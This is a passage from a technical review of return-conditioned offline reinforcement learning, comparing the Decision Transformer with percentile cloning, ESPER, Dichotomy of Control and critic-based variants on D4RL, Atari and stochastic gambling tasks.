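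On Atari, however, cloning the best 10% of the data did far worse than the Decision Transformer in Breakout, Pong and Seaquest, and in every game cloning all of the data beat cloning any smaller share. The less successful episodes were evidently useful. A tenth of the Atari data is only 50,000 steps, which is very little for learning to play from images.

The fairest Atari comparison is therefore with cloning on all the data, which used the same architecture and settings and lacked only the return input. Adding the return raised the Breakout score from 138.9 to 267.5 and the Pong score from 85.2 to 106.1, with a small gain in Seaquest and a small loss in Qbert. This is the paper's best evidence for transfer, because the network learned from all levels of play and could still be set to target the highest. It is unclear what carried over, since the poorer episodes may have taught the network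 how the game responds to actions or may only have helped it recognise the ball and the paddle.

A more direct test is to train a Decision Transformer on the best trajectories alone and see whether it gets worse. Omori, Dong and Ross did this in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), using the nine D4RL locomotion datasets with all reward moved to the end of each episode. The average score fell from 75.4 with all the data to 72.9 with the best 10% of trajectories. They take this as a sign that the Decision Transformer learns from poor trajectories as well as good ones.

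This evidence is weak, however. About two thirds of the difference comes from a single dataset, HalfCheetah medium-expert, where results varied widely between training runs. On the medium-replay datasets, which contain the most varied behaviour, training on the best 10% gave a slightly higher average than training on everything.

Omori and colleagues also ran percentile cloning with a small feedforward network, which has no attention. It averaged 78.2 and beat the full Decision Transformer on seven of the nine datasets, with about half as many parameters and a third of the training time. On two simulated robot-arm tasks, where each episode is scored only as a success or a failure, cloning only the successful episodes had a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for the Decision Transformer.

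They explain the similarity with a thought experiment. A Decision Transformer without return tokens would be ordinary behaviour cloning if the states contained everything relevant. When the only reward comes at the end, the return token has the same value throughout the episode and mainly marks the trajectory as good or bad. Conditioning on the good label should then resemble discarding the bad trajectories.

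### The same method without a transformer

If the Decision Transformer's performance comes mostly from the return label, a much simpler network should perform about as well. Emmons and colleagues tested this with a feedforward network that has two hidden layers of 1,024 units. It receives the current state and the desired average reward per remaining step, but no history. On twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, including three of random behaviour, it scored an average of 54.7, compared with 57.0 for the Decision Transformer and 56.2 for cloning the best 10% of trajectories.

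*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes from such results that return conditioning is what matters, not the transformer. This fits the locomotion tasks, where the current state describes the robot almost completely, but it doesn't fit Atari. When Chen and colleagues cut the history to a single step, the score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong, even though each state already contained several video frames. They suggest that the history helps the network identify which of the many policies in the data produced the actions it predicts.

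Results on the random datasets show the limits of selection more clearly. The feedforward network averaged 3.8 and the Decision Transformer 3.9, while CQL averaged 10.1. A robot that moves at random hardly ever runs, so the data contain almost no good running to select, and any useful information in the random movements did not help in reaching a high target return. Key-to-Door also had only random training data, but some of its trajectories reached the door.

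A network that serves many targets also has to be larger. Emmons and colleagues found that their best networks were generally bigger than those in standard reinforcement learning or imitation learning. They attribute this to the weights having to represent policies for other returns or goals as well as the best policy. Keeping the objective adjustable therefore uses part of the network's capacity, even if the user only requests the highest return.

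In some environments, the type of objective mattered more than the architecture. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must walk to a location in a maze. Trained on the same data, the feedforward network averaged 25.6 when conditioned on a return and 53.5 when conditioned on the goal's coordinates. The Decision Transformer, which received a return, averaged 19.8. In a simulated kitchen, where the robot must complete several tasks such as opening a microwave, return conditioning averaged 1.0 and goal conditioning averaged 54.0. Emmons and colleagues suspect that the spatial information in a goal helps the network generalise. A return of one marks an episode as successful but doesn't specify where the robot should go.

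### Moving the return out of the sequence

Two papers from 2026 reconsider whether the return should be a token in the sequence at all. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, start from the fact that neighbouring returns-to-go differ by the reward between them:

$$\hat{R}_i - \hat{R}_{i+1} = r_i$$

A window of returns-to-go therefore contains only the latest one, $\hat{R}_t$, and the rewards already received. If the recorded states and actions contain everything about the past that matters for the future, the old rewards add no useful information. The commuter's next move at the corner depends on the time, the place and the return she still wants, but not on the points she has already earned.

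Their Decoupled Decision Transformer passes only states and actions through the transformer. The latest return-to-go then rescales and shifts the result $x$ before the network predicts an action:

$$\gamma(\hat{R}_t) \odot \text{norm}(x) + \beta(\hat{R}_t)$$

Here $\text{norm}(x)$ is $x$ scaled to a standard mean and variance, $\odot$ multiplies the vectors element by element, and the network learns the functions $\gamma$ and $\beta$. In upside-down reinforcement learning, Srivastava and colleagues had similarly used the command to multiply the observation's features. The new design shortens the sequence from $3K$ to $2K$ tokens. Attention computation grows with the square of the length, so it falls to about four ninths of what it was.

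Across the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, the average score rose from 75.0 to 82.6. Nearly half of this gain came from one dataset, Hopper medium, which rose from 68.3 to 99.4. Wang and colleagues also tried keeping the original architecture and preventing it from using the old return tokens. This raised the average by only 0.4 points, so redundant information alone can't explain the improvement. How the latest return acts on the network seems to matter more, which fits Tanaka and colleagues' finding that ordinary attention makes little use of the returns.

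The argument for redundancy also has an important exception. Rewards can reveal something that the network does not easily extract from the state, such as whether a robot hand has just grasped an object. Most of the same team examined such tasks in a second paper, *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It proposes SlimDT, which also removes the return tokens from the sequence but can still use the whole recent history of returns to modify the state representations. On the locomotion tasks, SlimDT uses the rescaling method and has the same scores as the Decoupled Decision Transformer.

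On Adroit, a set of tasks in which a simulated hand uses a pen, a hammer or a door handle, rescaling by the current return worked poorly. A version of attention that compares the states with all recent returns did much better. Wang and colleagues attribute this to abrupt changes in the reward, which mark events that are hard to detect from the states and actions alone. They report an Adroit average of 53.1, against 32.2 for the Decision Transformer. The 53.1 average uses the best of eight variants for each dataset, and the best single variant averaged 48.3.

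The Adroit result separates two functions of the return tokens. The latest return-to-go specifies the objective, while the differences between earlier ones carry information about the environment. In the original Decision Transformer, the same tokens serve both functions. SlimDT's higher scores are not evidence of finer control over the objective, because the experiments used one fixed target return per task.

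## Gambling tasks: when a high return was luck

The Decision Transformer experiments used simulated-robot tasks and Atari games. These environments are deterministic or close to it, so repeating a recorded sequence of actions usually reproduces its return. In a more stochastic environment, an action may have earned a high return only because of a chance event, which a policy can't reproduce by imitating the action. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the consequences with a small gambling task.

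### A safe action and two gambles

The task has a single decision. Action $a_2$ always gives a reward of 1. Actions $a_0$ and $a_1$ are gambles that sometimes give a positive reward but have a negative average reward. The policy that collected the data chose each action one third of the time.

Suppose the user requests a return of 1. That return always follows $a_2$, follows $a_1$ half of the time and never follows $a_0$. The reweighting formula gives

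$$\pi(a_1 \mid 1) = \frac{\tfrac13 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac13 \times 0 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \times 1} = \frac13$$

and $a_2$ gets the other two thirds. When $a_1$ fails to pay 1, it loses 6 on average, so its mean payoff is $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 6 = -2.5$. The conditioned policy therefore averages $\tfrac13 \times (-2.5) + \tfrac23 \times 1 \approx -0.17$. It loses money even though a third of the training episodes show a safe way to get the requested return.

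Selecting episodes by their return causes the problem. Keeping only those with a return of 1 removes every episode in which $a_1$ lost, so $a_1$ looks as safe as $a_2$ in the rest. More data or a larger network can't correct this, because the formula already assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit.

Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 steps from this task and tried a range of target returns. Its best average return was −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 across three training runs. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) learned to take the safe action and averaged 1.0.

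### When a goal is reliably achievable

Paster and colleagues prove a theorem that identifies which goals a conditioned policy can reach reliably. They call a goal $z$ *consistently achievable* if the policy conditioned on $z$ achieves it with probability one. For any goal that occurs in the data, this is true exactly when

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, z)$$

at every step, where $h_t$ is the history of states and actions up to state $s_t$. The left side is the environment's transition probability. The right side is the frequency of the same transition among the recorded episodes that achieved $z$. Conditioning on the goal must leave the transition probabilities unchanged.

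The proof splits the probability of a recorded trajectory $\tau$ into the agent's part and the environment's part:

$$P(\tau \mid z) = \prod_t P(a_t \mid h_t, z) \; \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, z)$$

The conditioned policy copies the first product. When it acts, the environment supplies the transitions with probabilities that don't depend on $z$. If the condition holds, the policy generates trajectories with the same probabilities as the recorded ones that achieved $z$, so it always achieves $z$. Conversely, if the policy always achieves $z$, then learning that it achieved $z$ adds no information and cannot change the transition probabilities.

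In the gambling task, $a_1$ wins with probability one half, but among the episodes with a return of 1 it wins every time. This violates the condition, so a return of 1 is not consistently achievable by this method, although always taking $a_2$ would achieve it. The two-state example in which repeated upside-down training settles below the best policy also violates the condition. A deterministic environment always satisfies it, because each transition has a probability of zero or one whatever the goal.

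### Conditioning on average returns

The theorem also suggests a remedy, which is to condition on a property of a trajectory that depends on the agent's behaviour and not on chance. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER (short for "environment-stochasticity-independent representations"), constructs such a property in three phases.

1. A network assigns each recorded trajectory to a cluster. Training adjusts the clusters so that they help to predict the agent's actions but do not help to predict the environment's transitions.
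2. A second network estimates the average return of the trajectories in each cluster.
3. A Decision Transformer trains as usual, except that this average replaces the trajectory's own return.

The first phase is a contest between two networks. A transition predictor tries to predict the next state from the history, the action and the cluster $c$. The clustering network minimises

$$-\lambda_{\text{act}} \log p(a_t \mid s_t, c) + \lambda_{\text{adv}} \log p(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, c)$$

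where the two $\lambda$s set the relative weight of the terms. The first term falls when the cluster makes the recorded action easier to predict. The second falls when the cluster makes the next state harder to predict, so the clustering network avoids grouping trajectories by luck. With the second term alone, it could put every trajectory into one cluster, which would contain no information about luck or about behaviour.

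In the gambling task, a suitable clustering groups episodes by action. Every episode with $a_1$ then gets the label −2.5, whether the gamble won or lost. Every episode with $a_2$, the safe action, gets the label 1, so a request for a return of 1 matches only $a_2$.

Paster and colleagues also tested two games. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it has a 20% chance of failing to put a piece in the rightmost column when it should. Half the data come from a nearly optimal player and half from a player that fills the rightmost column and relies on the opponent not blocking it. Both players win some games, but only the first wins reliably. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

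The other game is a simplified form of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random and the player merges equal ones. The agent gets 1 for creating a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The table shows each method's best average return over three training runs. The maximum possible return is 1 in every task.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
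| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's Connect Four result is uncertain because the paper reports it inconsistently. The main table lists 0.80, but according to the text, the return-conditioned agent never averaged more than 0.2, which corresponds to winning about 60% of games. A version with a feedforward network instead of a transformer scored 0.24. ESPER beat return conditioning whichever figure is correct, but its advantage could be as small as 0.19 or as large as about 0.8. The inconsistency also makes it unclear whether the Decision Transformer or CQL came second.

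ESPER also gave the user finer control. A game of 2048 ends with a return of 0 or 1, so an agent trained on ordinary return labels can learn only those two targets. ESPER's labels are average returns, which in this game are chances of winning. By changing the target, the user could make the agent win anywhere from 30% to 80% of its games. The ordinary agent won about 60% at most, and increasing its data from 250,000 steps to 5 million did not help.

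In a deterministic environment, the clusters don't improve the transition predictor's predictions, so training doesn't penalize the clustering network for giving each trajectory its own cluster. With one trajectory per cluster, the average return is that trajectory's own return, and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning. This matches the results on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, where ESPER averaged 64.2 and Paster and colleagues' Decision Transformer averaged 62.7.

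However, training now needs an adequate model of how the environment responds to actions, because a poor transition predictor can't detect information about luck in the clusters. In the gambling task, agents whose clusters helped the predictor did worse. Training two networks against each other can also be unstable, and a dataset usually allows many different clusterings, so performance can vary between runs.

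### Separating actions from luck

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar remedy. It illustrates the problem with a choice between $a_1$, which pays 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, and $a_2$, which always pays 10. If the user requests 100, the highest return in the data, the conditioned policy always takes $a_1$ and earns an average of 1.

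Their method replaces the return with a *latent variable* $z$, a vector that a network computes from the recorded future of each trajectory. The policy learns to predict actions from the history and $z$, under two constraints:

$$\text{MI}(r_t; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \text{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0$$

MI is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another and is zero when they are independent. Once the history and current action are known, $z$ must therefore give no further information about the next reward or state. It may still contain information about the agent's later actions. Earlier methods limited the total information in $z$. A strict limit removes information about actions as well as luck, while a loose one leaves in some information about luck.

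Since $z$ has no obvious meaning to a user, the algorithm chooses it using two more networks. One learns which values of $z$ are likely from the starting state, and the other, a value function $V(z)$, predicts the return for each value. Before an episode, the algorithm samples many candidates, picks the one with the highest predicted return and gives it to the policy.

Yang and colleagues prove that $V(z)$ then equals the average return the policy achieves. The proof assumes that the constraints hold exactly, that the data reflect the environment's true probabilities and that the networks fit the data perfectly. In practice, the method only penalizes violations of the constraints, so they hold approximately.

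Unlike ESPER, their method covers random rewards as well as random transitions, and it gives the policy $z$ itself instead of an average return. Suppose the commuter's bus trips and bicycle trips formed two clusters with the same average return. ESPER would give both clusters the same label and train the policy on a mixture of them, whereas separate values of $z$ can distinguish them.

Yang and colleagues also found an error in the first version of Paster and colleagues' theorem, which accounted for only the latest state and action. The corrected theorem requires a policy with memory and a condition on the entire history. In practice, ESPER still worked well with policies that had no memory.

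On FrozenLake, where an agent crosses an icy grid and sometimes slips sideways, the advantage of Yang and colleagues' method over the Decision Transformer depended on the quality of the data. They recorded a trained agent while replacing some of its actions with random ones. With 30% random actions, the two methods performed similarly. With 70%, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain behaviour cloning, while their method still learned reasonable policies. Their method also generally beat the Decision Transformer on simulated robots with random disturbances, especially on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid.

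### A bound for nearly deterministic environments

Ordinary return conditioning might still be good enough when an environment is only slightly random. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound on how far the average return can fall below the target. Their theorem covers a policy fitted perfectly to unlimited data, in episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. The function $f(s)$ gives the return requested in state $s$, and the theorem makes three assumptions about $f$ and the environment.

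- **Return coverage.** From every starting state $s_1$, the requested return $f(s_1)$ occurs in the data with probability at least $\alpha$.
- **Near determinism.** Each action in each state has one usual reward and next state, and the probability of anything else is at most $\epsilon$.
- **Consistency.** After a reward $r$ and a move from $s$ to $s'$, the new request is $f(s') = f(s) - r$. The Decision Transformer's subtraction of rewards from the target does this.

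If $J(\pi_f)$ is the average return of the conditioned policy, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

where the expectation is over starting states, which may be random. Suppose episodes last ten steps, the requested return appears in 10% of the data and unusual outcomes have probability 0.001. The shortfall is then at most $0.001 \times (10 + 2) \times 100 = 1.2$, on a scale where the highest possible return is 10. If unusual outcomes have probability 0.01, the limit rises to 12, which is more than the highest possible return and so guarantees nothing.

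When $\epsilon$ is zero, the bound is also zero. In a deterministic environment, a policy with full coverage is therefore optimal if the user requests the best achievable return from each starting state. CQL and other dynamic programming methods don't require the environment to be nearly deterministic or the user to know what return to request.

The bound contains the ratio $\epsilon/\alpha$, so when the requested return is rare, a small amount of randomness can still leave the achieved return far below the requested one. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the first action always returns $1 - \epsilon$, while the second returns 1 with probability $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. If a user requests 1, the model always chooses the second action and gets an average return of only $\epsilon$. Requesting $1 - \epsilon$ solves the problem here, because only the first action gives that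 return.

Another example has no such solution. Each action gives a return of either 1 or 0. The better action gives a return of 1 with probability $1 - \epsilon$, and the worse one does so with probability $\epsilon$. The behaviour policy takes the better action with probability $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this gives the following probabilities.

| | Better action | Worse action |
|---|---|---|
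| Behaviour policy | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Chance of a return of 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Policy conditioned on a return of 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Policy conditioned on a return of 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In 100 episodes, the behaviour policy takes the better action about 10 times and the worse action about 90 times, and wins about 9 episodes with each. Since the wins are split evenly between the two actions, a policy conditioned on a win takes each action half of the time and averages a return of 0.5. Always taking the better action would average 0.9. Requesting a return of 0, the only other return in the data, gives an average of about 0.11.

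The shortfall is $\tfrac12 - \epsilon$, so it grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks and the environment becomes more predictable, as long as the data change with it. This happens because the better action becomes rarer in the data at the same rate as the worse action's lucky wins. Yang and colleagues tested this example with 1,000 samples and values of $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.5. Their method came close to the best possible average throughout, while return conditioning remained indifferent between the actions.

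### Conditioning as cautious improvement

The conditioned policy in the last example looks better when compared with the behaviour policy that produced the data. The behaviour policy averages $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, so conditioning on a return of 1 nearly triples the success rate, though it stays far below 0.9. Russo argues that this is the right comparison for judging the method. He treats conditioning on success as one cautious step of policy improvement and works out exactly which optimisation problem that step solves.

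It is a *trust-region* problem, which means maximising an estimate of the improvement while keeping the new policy close to the old one. Let $L(\pi)$ be the improvement in success rate that $\pi$ would bring if it visited the same states as the behaviour policy $\beta$. The policy conditioned on success is an exact solution of

$$\max_\pi L(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s d^+(s)\, \chi^2(\pi, \beta \mid s) \le \sum_s d^+(s)\, \mathcal{I}(s)$$

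Here $d^+(s)$ is the average number of visits to state $s$ in a successful episode. The distance between the policies is the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi, \beta \mid s) = \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \beta(a \mid s)\big)^2}{\beta(a \mid s)}$$

The limit on this distance depends on the variance of the actions' success probabilities divided by the square of their mean. This is the ratio that determined the commuter's relative gain, and Russo calls it the *action-influence* $\mathcal{I}(s)$. It is high when the behaviour policy's choices in state $s$ matter to the outcome and zero when they make no difference. The data determine the limit, whereas in most trust-region methods the user sets it.

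Russo proves that three quantities are equal in every state: the action-influence, the distance between the old and new policies, and the relative improvement from choosing one action with the new policy before returning to the old one. None can be negative, so exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. Using the new policy for the rest of the episode improves the success rate at least as much as using it for one action.

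The equality is easy to check for his two-armed bandit, whose arms have success rates of 0.495 and 0.505. The variance of the success probabilities is $0.005^2 = 0.000025$ and their mean is 0.5, so the action-influence is $0.000025 / 0.25 = 0.0001$. The conditioned policy chooses the arms with probability 0.495 and 0.505, so its distance from the uniform behaviour policy is also $2 \times 0.005^2 / 0.5 = 0.0001$. The relative improvement is also 0.01%, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, so the method does no damage here but hardly changes the policy.

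An engineer can detect this failure without running the new policy. Computing the distance between the policies requires only their action probabilities in states from the successful episodes. A distance close to zero means conditioning achieved almost nothing.

The distance measure also penalizes the same increase in probability more when the action is rare. Raising an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds $0.1^2 / 0.5 = 0.02$ to the divergence, but raising it from 0.01 to 0.11 adds $0.1^2 / 0.01 = 1$. So if the best action is rare in the data, the conditioned policy can give it only a limited probability, unless its success rate is far above average.

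The guarantee holds for exact conditioning, which a trained network only approximates. Russo shows that the resulting error in the success rate is at most $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the network's excess training loss. $M$ measures the mismatch between the states in successful recorded episodes and the states the conditioned policy visits. With deterministic transitions, the two match and $M$ is 1. In a stochastic environment, successful episodes also contain states the agent reached by luck, so the training data may be less representative of the states the policy visits.

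### A high return as a proxy

Russo's guarantee seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' example, in which requesting a return of 100 produces an average return of 1. If the behaviour policy chooses the gamble and the sure payment of 10 equally often, its average return is 5.5, so conditioning on a return of 100 makes the policy much worse.

This happens because the guarantee concerns the success rate, and success here means a return of 100. Conditioning doubles the probability of that return from 0.005 to 0.01, but the user wants a high average return. Russo calls a return threshold a *proxy* for this objective, and a proxy can be misaligned with what the user wants.

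He also describes a way to label trajectories that reflects their average return. It rescales every return to lie between 0 and 1, then marks each trajectory as a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. The overall success rate then equals the average rescaled return, so conditioning on success can't lower that average. In Yang and colleagues' example, dividing the returns by 100 gives the gamble a success probability of 0.01 and the sure payment 0.1.

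| | Gamble | Sure payment | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.50 |
| Conditioned on faithful success labels | 0.09 | 0.91 | 9.18 |
| Conditioned on a return of 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Russo gives a formula for comparing the two kinds of label. The improvement from a proxy, divided by the improvement from faithful labels, is

$$\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal{I}} / \mathcal{I}} \times \rho$$

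where $\tilde{\mathcal{I}}$ is the action-influence under the proxy, $\mathcal{I}$ is the action-influence under the faithful labels and $\rho$ is the correlation between the values they give to the actions. In this example, $\tilde{\mathcal{I}}$ is 1, $\mathcal{I}$ is about 0.67 and $\rho$ is −1, because the proxy prefers the worse action. The ratio is about −1.22, which turns a gain of 3.68 into a loss of 4.5.

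A proxy can also do better than the faithful labels, as another of Russo's examples shows. One arm out of 100 reliably pays about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but tend to pay close to 0 or 1. If the behaviour policy picks uniformly, faithful labels raise the good arm's probability only from 1% to about 1.8%. A moderately high threshold improves the average return much more, because the good arm nearly always passes it and the others usually don't. But if the threshold is too high, the volatile arms pass it more often than the good arm, and the average return falls below that of the behaviour policy.

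In Paster and colleagues' gambling task, a target of 1 is a reasonable proxy. Both gambles lose on average, so the random behaviour policy averages less than −0.5, and the conditioned policy's average of −0.17 is an improvement. The conditioned policy's main fault is excessive caution, since it keeps a third of its probability on a bad gamble. Yang and colleagues' example, by contrast, shows misalignment. A user who sees only a disappointing return can't tell which problem occurred, although comparing the return with the behaviour policy's average would help.

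Randomness does not always greatly harm return-conditioned models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a simulation in which a shop sets prices for 30 units of perishable stock over 20 periods with random demand. The data came from a nearly optimal pricing policy, and the target return was within reach. A return-conditioned feedforward network earned 97.0% of the optimal return and a Decision Transformer 96.3%, but plain behaviour cloning earned 96.8%, so the target return added almost nothing. When 90% of the behaviour policy's prices were random, both return-conditioned methods fell to about 86%, while cloning stayed at 95% or above.

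### Evidence and objectives

These failures occur because a conditioned policy treats its input as evidence of which action was taken. In training, the network learns to predict the action someone probably took, given the return that followed. When a user enters a target return, the network makes the same kind of prediction, as if that return had already happened. Pursuing an objective instead requires comparing the average results of the available actions. In a deterministic environment, both methods select the same actions when the target is the best achievable return, because only the best actions lead to it. In a stochastic environment, a high return can come from good luck as well as from a good action, so the policy imitates actions that needed luck.

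This limits separability even for objectives that appear in the training data. Changing the target changes the behaviour, but the user can't assume it will achieve the new target on average. Both remedies reduce the problem by using a model of the environment during training to separate the effects of actions from luck. Part of the system must therefore learn how the environment responds to actions before the conditioning input can work as an objective.

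The remedies also fix part of the objective during training, namely how to summarise the possible results of an action. ESPER uses the average return, but a player facing an unknown opponent may care more about the worst case. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high return in a game may be due to weak play by the opponent. Tang and colleagues' Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer (2024) therefore labels its data with the return the agent would get against the strongest opposing play. These labels are accurate only if the game itself has no randomness. A user can enter a different target return into either system, but switching from average to worst-case returns would require relabelling the data and retraining.

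## Asking for a return the data do not contain

The gambling tasks cause trouble with returns that the data contain, but a user may also request a higher return than any in the data. The reweighting formula then gives $0/0$, so the outcome depends on how the network extrapolates. Chen and colleagues found an encouraging case in the Atari game Seaquest, where a Decision Transformer exceeded the best return in its data when they requested a higher one.

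The best return in the Seaquest data is low, however. The network scored only 2.5 there, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) requested five times the best return in their Seaquest data. Their network also scored far above that best return, but reached only 1.4 on the same scale. Chen and colleagues' plain cloning policy, which has no target input, scored 2.1, so a network can apparently beat the best recorded Seaquest return without responding to a high target.

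### Targets above the best recorded return

Nguyen and colleagues tested high targets more systematically with Walker, one of the simulated robots in D4RL. They trained a Decision Transformer and the feedforward network from Emmons and colleagues on the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, then raised the target past the best return in each dataset.

On the medium and medium-expert data, both networks still performed well at these targets. On the medium-replay data, the feedforward network's return rose with the target up to about the best return in the data, then fell quickly. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the data, since most medium-replay trajectories have low returns and provide little information about how to respond to a high target.

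The collapse makes it risky to choose a target without testing it. Emmons and colleagues had tuned the target for each dataset by running the policy in the environment, which offline learning is largely meant to avoid. When Nguyen and colleagues instead requested the expert return every time, the feedforward network scored −0.4 on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, slightly worse than random behaviour. Capping the target at the best return in the data does not fully solve the problem, because on Walker's medium data a target of 80% of that return worked better.

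The Decision Transformer performed steadily on all three Walker datasets. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the model could give an unfamiliar return token little weight in its attention layers and predict the action from the other tokens. The feedforward network can't do this, because it takes the state and the return together. To test the idea, they joined each return and state into a single token. The modified Decision Transformer's performance then depended strongly on the target return and fell quickly when the target exceeded the range of the data.

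The ordinary Decision Transformer is therefore stable at extreme targets at least partly because it can act without using the target. That ability probably also makes it less responsive to reasonable targets. Tanaka and colleagues found weak attention to returns in a network that overshot every target they tried.

### Preventing the collapse

Nguyen and colleagues propose two changes to training. *Trajectory weighting* makes high-return trajectories more common in training without discarding the others. It sorts the trajectories into 20 bins by return and samples bin $b$ with probability proportional to

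$$\frac{f(b)}{f(b) + \lambda}\,\exp\left(-\frac{r^\star - \bar{r}_b}{\kappa}\right)$$

where $f(b)$ is the bin's share of the data, $\bar{r}_b$ is its average return and $r^\star$ is the best return in the data. Suppose $\kappa$ is 100 and the best return is 1,000. The exponential factor is about 0.37 for a bin that averages 900 and 0.007 for one that averages 500. The other factor limits the influence of a handful of exceptional trajectories. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it is 0.5 for a bin with 1% of the data and 0.09 for a bin with 0.1%.

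*Conservative regularisation* creates training examples with targets above the returns in the data. It takes the top 5% of trajectories by return, adds a random positive number to every return-to-go and trains the network to predict the recorded actions. The number is large enough to raise the initial return-to-go to at least the best return in the data. If that return is 1,000, a trajectory with a return of 980 might become an example of how to act when the target is 1,500. When Nguyen and colleagues applied this to all trajectories instead of the top 5%, results on the medium-replay data were poor because the network learned to respond to very high targets with the actions of bad trajectories.

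The table shows the feedforward network's scores on three datasets when the target was the expert return.

| Dataset | Original | Weighting only | Regularisation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 16.2 | 4.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 |
| Walker medium-replay | 54.0 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 72.8 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 87.7 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 87.7 |

On HalfCheetah, weighting alone made the problem worse, and nearly all of the improvement came from regularisation. Over the nine locomotion datasets, the two changes together raised the feedforward network's average from 64.6 to 76.5 and the Decision Transformer's from 66.7 to 71.9. Both remained behind conservative Q-learning (CQL). In AntMaze, where every return is 0 or 1 and there is no higher return to request, regularisation made little difference, but weighting raised the average from 18.3 to 29.2.

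These changes prevent the collapse, but they don't make the network achieve higher targets. The regulariser trains it to respond to any target above the returns in the data roughly as if the user had requested the best recorded behaviour, so performance levels off instead of falling. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether strong performance beyond the data is possible, and how to get it.

### Checking the response to each target

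A policy whose achieved return levels off when the target exceeds the returns in the data could still follow lower targets closely. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* tests this with much more closely spaced targets than earlier work. For each D4RL robot, the target returns are spaced 100 apart, from random to expert performance. The paper runs the policy 30 times per target and computes the root-mean-square gap between the requested and achieved scores, on the scale from 0 to 100.

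The table compares Q-Align DT, the paper's proposed model, with the Decision Transformer and Tanaka and colleagues' Return-Aligned Decision Transformer. Lower numbers are better.

| Dataset | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned | Q-Align DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 30.9 | 50.2 | 17.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 29.2 | 25.2 | 12.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 19.8 | 17.6 | 1.2 |
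| Average of nine datasets | 21.4 | 18.6 | 9.0 |

In the paper's plots, the Decision Transformer barely responded to the target on HalfCheetah, whereas Chen and colleagues had found that requested and achieved returns were almost equal for the same robot. The range of targets may explain part of the difference, since the weaker datasets contain few or no expert-level returns. A policy that followed every target perfectly up to a score of 40 and then levelled off would have an error of about 27, while one that scored 40 whatever the target would have an error of about 31. On weak data, the error therefore hardly distinguishes a policy that can't exceed the data from one that ignores the target.

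Q-Align DT adds a *critic*, which is an action-value function $Q(s, a)$. Training shifts the returns-to-go in a recorded sequence by a random amount $\delta$ and compares the action predicted before the shift, $\hat{a}$, with the action predicted after it, $\hat{a}^\delta$. If the target rose, the new action should have at least as high a value, and if the target fell, it should have no higher a value. When the order is wrong, the loss increases by

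$$\lambda\,\big|Q(s, \hat{a}^\delta) - Q(s, \hat{a})\big|$$

and when the order is right, the penalty is zero. The usual loss for predicting recorded actions remains, so the data still determine what each target means.

The critic learns by dynamic programming alongside the policy. Its estimates are based on the policy choosing later actions under a raised target, so they can reflect better behaviour than the average in the data. Training the critic first and then freezing it raised the error on the three medium datasets from 9.2 to 28.0. Much of the added error was at low targets, where the robot often fell over early and received almost no reward.

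Using a critic does not guarantee better control. Two earlier methods, QT and QCS, used critics to push the policy towards high-value actions regardless of the target. They scored higher than the Decision Transformer on D4RL, but their average errors were 34.2 and 32.8. Q-Align DT combined high scores with a low error because its penalty concerns only the order of the actions. The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer still followed targets more closely than Q-Align DT on two of the three Hopper datasets.

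### Rare returns in a deterministic environment

Even a return that the data could contain may be too rare to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with an example in which every action has a fixed result, so the environment involves no luck.

An episode lasts $H$ steps and begins with a choice between two branches. On the good branch, one action earns 1 point each time the agent repeats it, and on the bad branch the corresponding action earns half a point. Any other action ends the run of rewards. The behaviour policy picks each branch half of the time, then takes the rewarding action with probability 0.1 at each step on the good branch and 0.5 on the bad one.

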